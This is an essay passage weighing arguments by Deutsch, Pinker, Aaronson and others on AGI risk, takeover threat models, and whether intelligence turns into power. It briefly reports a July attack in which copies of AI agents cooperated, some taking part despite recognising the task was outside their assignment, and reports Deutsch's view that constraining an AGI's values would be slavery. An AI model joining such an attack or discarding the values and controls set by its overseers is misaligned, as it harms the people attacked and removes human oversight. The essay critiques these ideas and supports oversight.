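Deutsch replies that we needn't treat AGIs as opponents. He told Walker that they will be people with rights, and that making them perform huge computations for us would be slavery. Deutsch and Siskin say that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking would be slavery too. Deutsch thinks that if AI ever did destroy us, the most plausible way would be a slave revolt, though he guesses that we won't make the mistake of enslaving AGIs. He thinks that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join our society would be a crime against both the AGI and humanity.

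Deutsch's evidence is that modern societies already live with creative minds. These societies have what Popper called traditions of criticism, which let people challenge almost anything while the society stays stable. Deutsch reckons that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, which would mean at most about eighty such people in the world today.

That figure is less reassuring for AGIs, because they can be copies of each other. A bad upbringing produces one dangerous adult, but if a company ran a million copies of an AGI that turned out badly, all of them would be dangerous.

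Pinker also objected that a mind's goals are separate from its intelligence, so we could build a brilliant machine that had no wish to be free. Deutsch answered that a creative machine can't be obedient. Nobody in 1900 could have guessed that uranium would help supply the world's electricity, so a machine that couldn't think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. He thinks a creative mind must likewise be able to change its values, or it will eventually stop making progress.

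The uranium example is a good reason to let a machine consider any idea, but a weaker reason to expect it to give up any goal. A mother trying to cure her sick child may revise everything she believes about medicine and still want to cure the child. If Deutsch is right anyway, we couldn't rely on an AGI to keep the values we gave it, so a good upbringing would guarantee less.

This part of Deutsch's case relies on universality. If an AGI had reasons that no person could ever follow, we couldn't criticise them, and it could only ask us to trust it. But universality isn't enough, because two minds that understand each other's arguments can still want something only one of them can have. Cortés and Moctezuma were both universal explainers and had an interpreter, yet their peoples still went to war. The rest of Deutsch's case depends on a shared culture. Spaniards and Mexica had little of that,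 but AI systems that learn from human writing would start with much more.

### The same tools, and many minds

People could also defend themselves with AI. In chess, a person playing against a program could use a program of their own. If theirs were 100 rating points weaker, their expected score would be about 36 percent instead of 1.7 percent, even if they understood none of its moves. This defence requires access to a good AI that works for them. It doesn't require people to be universal explainers, unless they want to match the opposing AI by augmenting their own brains.

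ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports a talk by Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders. When the company tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety restrictions prevented them from handling the attackers' methods. The company eventually used an open model, which it could run and adapt itself. Wolf acknowledged that open models can help attackers in the same way.

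Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also favours open models and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) rightly notes that this is his personal estimate, not a result of the investigation.

Another hope is that many AIs with different interests would keep each other in check, as companies and governments do. Pinker told Walker that a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat all the technology companies and governments combined. When asked about malicious people using AI, he was less sure that the defenders would always win. A balance of power requires only that rivals have roughly similar strength and don't join forces, so it doesn't depend on universality.

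The July agents cooperated, and some took part even though they had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. But they came from the same company, most were working on the same kind of problem, and many were copies of one model. So their cooperation is weak evidence about whether AIs that belong to rivals would cooperate.

Rivalry among stronger parties may not help a weaker one. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés partly to bring down the Mexica, their old enemies. They succeeded, but then lived under Spanish rule for three centuries, with some privileges that other cities didn't have.

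### Does intelligence turn into power?

All these replies assume that a superintelligence would be powerful, which Pinker doubts. He argues in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, published by Aaronson, that "superintelligence" is like "superpower". We can imagine Superman, but there is no single thing we could increase to produce his flight, great strength and X-ray vision. Machines that fly and machines that see X-rays use different technologies. Pinker thinks intelligence is likewise a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems and not others.

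Aaronson replied that we would recognise a superintelligence if we met one, so the only question is whether it can exist. Like Chalmers, he saw no reason to think that human brains were near the physical limit, and he noted that the width of the birth canal had restricted their size. Besides, somebody from a few centuries ago would think we already have superpowers, since we can call up almost anyone on a handheld screen. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubted that a single device would ever play music, do calculations and order food. Each of these was hard to achieve, but the sceptic would have been wrong to conclude that no device could do them all.

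Pinker answered that AI had failed even at driving a car, despite enormous investment. That argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, when driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities.

One of Aaronson's readers, Peter Gerdes, took Pinker to mean that a machine with excellent reasoning might be like a really smart person, who could hardly take over the world. This form of the objection is more useful because it concerns power and doesn't depend on what we call intelligence. But Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet applies here too. John von Neumann's lack of power is no evidence about how much power a mind would have if it thought 10,000 times as fast as everyone else, or ran as a thousand copies that could work together.

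Pinker gave Walker a more specific reason for doubt, which Deutsch shares. Slow experiments would limit even an AI that thinks very fast, just as they would limit an intelligence explosion. An AI that did 27 years of thinking in a day would still have only one day's results from a clinical trial. This seriously limits anyone who needs a new drug or a new kind of factory, and it doesn't depend on universality.

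This limit is weaker where the necessary knowledge already exists or experiments are quick. Cortés, for example, made no scientific discoveries. The July attack took place entirely on computers, where an agent can try something and see the result within seconds, and it was largely over in less than a week.

Alexander's simpler reply to Pinker, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that at some point a later model will be more intelligent than people. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. But it does need more, because a model's power would depend not only on its intelligence but also on what people connected it to, how many copies they ran, and how closely they watched it.

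According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, Pinker admits that he underestimated both language models and the recklessness of the companies that release them. He worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints, and he recommends careful engineering, independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Independent overseers could notice warning signs that a company had missed, and human control would let people act on them even if they didn't yet understand what the AI was trying to do.
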